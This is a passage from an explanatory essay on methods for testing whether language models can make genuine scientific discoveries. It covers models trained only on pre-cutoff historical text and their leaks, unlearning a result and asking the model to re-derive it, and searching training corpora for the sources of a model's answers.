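*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a modest bias in forecasts of returns from news. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) call such a model's accuracy a conservative lower bound. That seems right, because a stronger model with the same cutoff could presumably get more out of the same headlines.

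These models are weak. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, the 2024 version of DatedGPT scored 23.7%, about the same as guessing. Small models without a date limit did little better, so their weakness is mainly due to their size. Each training run took about 2,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips, and every cutoff needs a separate run.

### Historical models and their leaks

The historical models have much earlier cutoffs. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. To measure how the old text affected performance, they trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web pages, with the same amount of computing. The two did about equally well on basic language and number skills. The old-text model did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions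 that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from bad scans. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which are worse for this purpose than ordinary transcription errors.

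Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested how well several historical models' knowledge is confined to the period before their cutoff dates. They asked about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards and counted an answer as recall if it gave correct information that was not in the question. They also tested the models on easy school science questions before any instruction training.

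| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | Not tested | Not tested | 77.4% |

The leak rates are low, and some of the answers counted as leaks may just elaborate on the question and happen to be right. When an answer also had to give the right year, only TypewriterLM recalled any later events, at a rate of 0.1%. But a model that recalls a fifth of what it was supposed to learn could have read about many later events that it doesn't recall, and the model with the best recall also leaked the most.

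Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to later volumes of long-running journals. These had passed the filter because library records can date a journal by the year it began. Levine and colleagues point to modern introductions and footnotes in old books as another source of leaks. Their filter missed enough later text that an earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

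A less direct check measures the probability a model assigns to descriptions of events from each decade. This probability should fall for events after the cutoff, and for talkie it did, especially for the 1950s and 1960s. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a classical Chinese model, notes that such a fall, like a drop in test scores, needs comparison with a control model.

The supply of old text also limits how strong these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Other languages may have far less. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish from before 1918.

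### Asking an old model for a later discovery

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists know the answer, so it is easy to grade, and nothing written before the cutoff contains it. A modern model can't be tested this way because its training text already includes the theory.

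The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with text from before 1900. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that Hla described physical puzzles to his model, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible physical language with little sign of understanding.

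We can't learn much from either the good answer or the failures. Two centuries before the cutoff, Newton had proposed that light consists of particles, so the good answer may repeat an old theory. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which was a large part of how Einstein reached general relativity. As for the failures, GPT-1900 gets only 36.7% of easy science questions right, where guessing would give about 25%, so it was never likely to find quantum mechanics.

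Leaks are a problem here too. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version's training data included some post-1900 text, so there is a separate version without it. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 also learned instruction-following from answers that modern language models had written freely.

A stricter test would ask for a number that only the new theory gives. In 1911 Einstein published a figure for how much the sun bends starlight, and general relativity later gave twice that value. A model with a 1911 cutoff could copy the wrong figure, but the correct one would not be in its training data.

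Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models cannot pass such a test. Einstein had too few observations to find the theory by generalizing from data, and he couldn't deduce its starting assumptions because deduction itself requires assumptions. He had to invent an explanation, and Zahavy thinks language models have no mechanism for that, though he accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest.

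An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, which 张 also describes, gives this view some support. They gave a model many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different, wrong law for each. I don't think the argument is conclusive, though, because a model could propose thousands of assumptions and use deduction to discard the bad ones. Nobody has yet trained a date-limited model strong enough to test this.

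Smaller leaps can already be tested. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts per problem. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus to a minus. Counterparts trained on modern text did far better, but the old-text models improved slowly with size. Levine and colleagues also suggest testing whether such models can arrive at inventions from after the cutoff, such as those in Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper.

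### Removing a result and asking for it again

Instead of training a weak model on old text, researchers can take a strong modern model and try to remove one result from it. This is called unlearning, and it usually means further training that makes the unwanted text less likely. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using it as a test of discovery:

1. Choose a theorem or algorithm and list everything that gives it away, including paraphrases, proofs, code and the intermediate results that lead to it.
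2. Make the model unlearn the whole list.
3. Check the removal with reworded questions, and with a little retraining to see whether the knowledge comes back.
4. Give the model basic axioms and tools, ask it to derive the result, and have a proof checker or hidden tests judge the answer.

If the removal worked, a model that reached the result could not have recalled it or many of the expert arguments that lead to it. A fresh question leaves those arguments in the training data. It is hard to decide how much to put on the list, because a short list may leave the result one easy step away, while a long one may remove mathematics that any derivation would need. Yang does not report an experiment.

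Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models could reinvent algorithms they had been made to unlearn. The models failed to recover nearly half of the target algorithms, and those they recovered tended to be simple. Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on the models' ability to reinvent algorithms, because some of the knowledge may have survived unlearning.

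But unlearning can also damage abilities that a derivation needs, which would make the rate too low. Recovery fell by 19–39% even when they only stopped the models from writing an algorithm's name, without any unlearning. This removed no knowledge, so a failure to produce an algorithm doesn't prove that the model lacks knowledge of it.

Researchers also need evidence that the model had learned the result to begin with. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) compares scientific text from OLMo's training data with 97 samples from papers published later. The average surprise per token was 0.24 for the first group and 3.88 for the second, or typical token probabilities of about 79% and 2%. The gap is strong evidence of exposure, although newer papers may also be harder to predict.

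Two cheaper approaches leave the model unchanged. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues describe known discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terms, which makes recall harder but not impossible. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) instead checks in advance what models can recall. A model counts as recalling a formula if, given only a description of the variables, it produces the published formula in at least three of five attempts. For 9.3% of the tasks, all the models recalled the formula, so those tasks are poor tests of discovery.

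Researchers can also choose which facts to put in the training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training sets about materials and gene regulation. Models made more discoveries when that share was larger.

The idea resembles the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical rule. If 200 of 1,000 observations are of things seen only once, about 20% of further observations will be of things not yet seen. A model that matches its data well should assign a similar share of its probability to facts absent from its training data. As the theory predicts, the effect weakened when the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. But the experiments used existing open-weight models, so some of the discoveries may have been in the original pretraining text.

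### Searching the training text

When a developer publishes a model's entire training text, researchers can search that text for the sources of an answer the model has given. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for exact wording in a trillion tokens, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) matches a model's output to its training text. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) adds searches for similar wording, 95% of which took less than 0.3 seconds on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

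A search of the training text can turn up the method or opinion behind an answer, which a fresh answer set can't do. Exact matching would probably have traced the "T-patterns" in the Möbius band solutions to Schwartz's paper, if that paper was in the training text. It could easily miss the same argument in other notation or another language, or one whose steps are spread over several papers. So an empty search doesn't prove that an answer is original. A match doesn't prove that the model used the source either, although influence functions can help estimate whether it did.

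Searching a training corpus doesn't weaken the model, but outsiders can search only fully open corpora, and the developers of the strongest models keep theirs private. A company such as OpenAI could still search its own corpus for the key steps of Astra's Erdős proofs and publish the matches without releasing the rest of the text.
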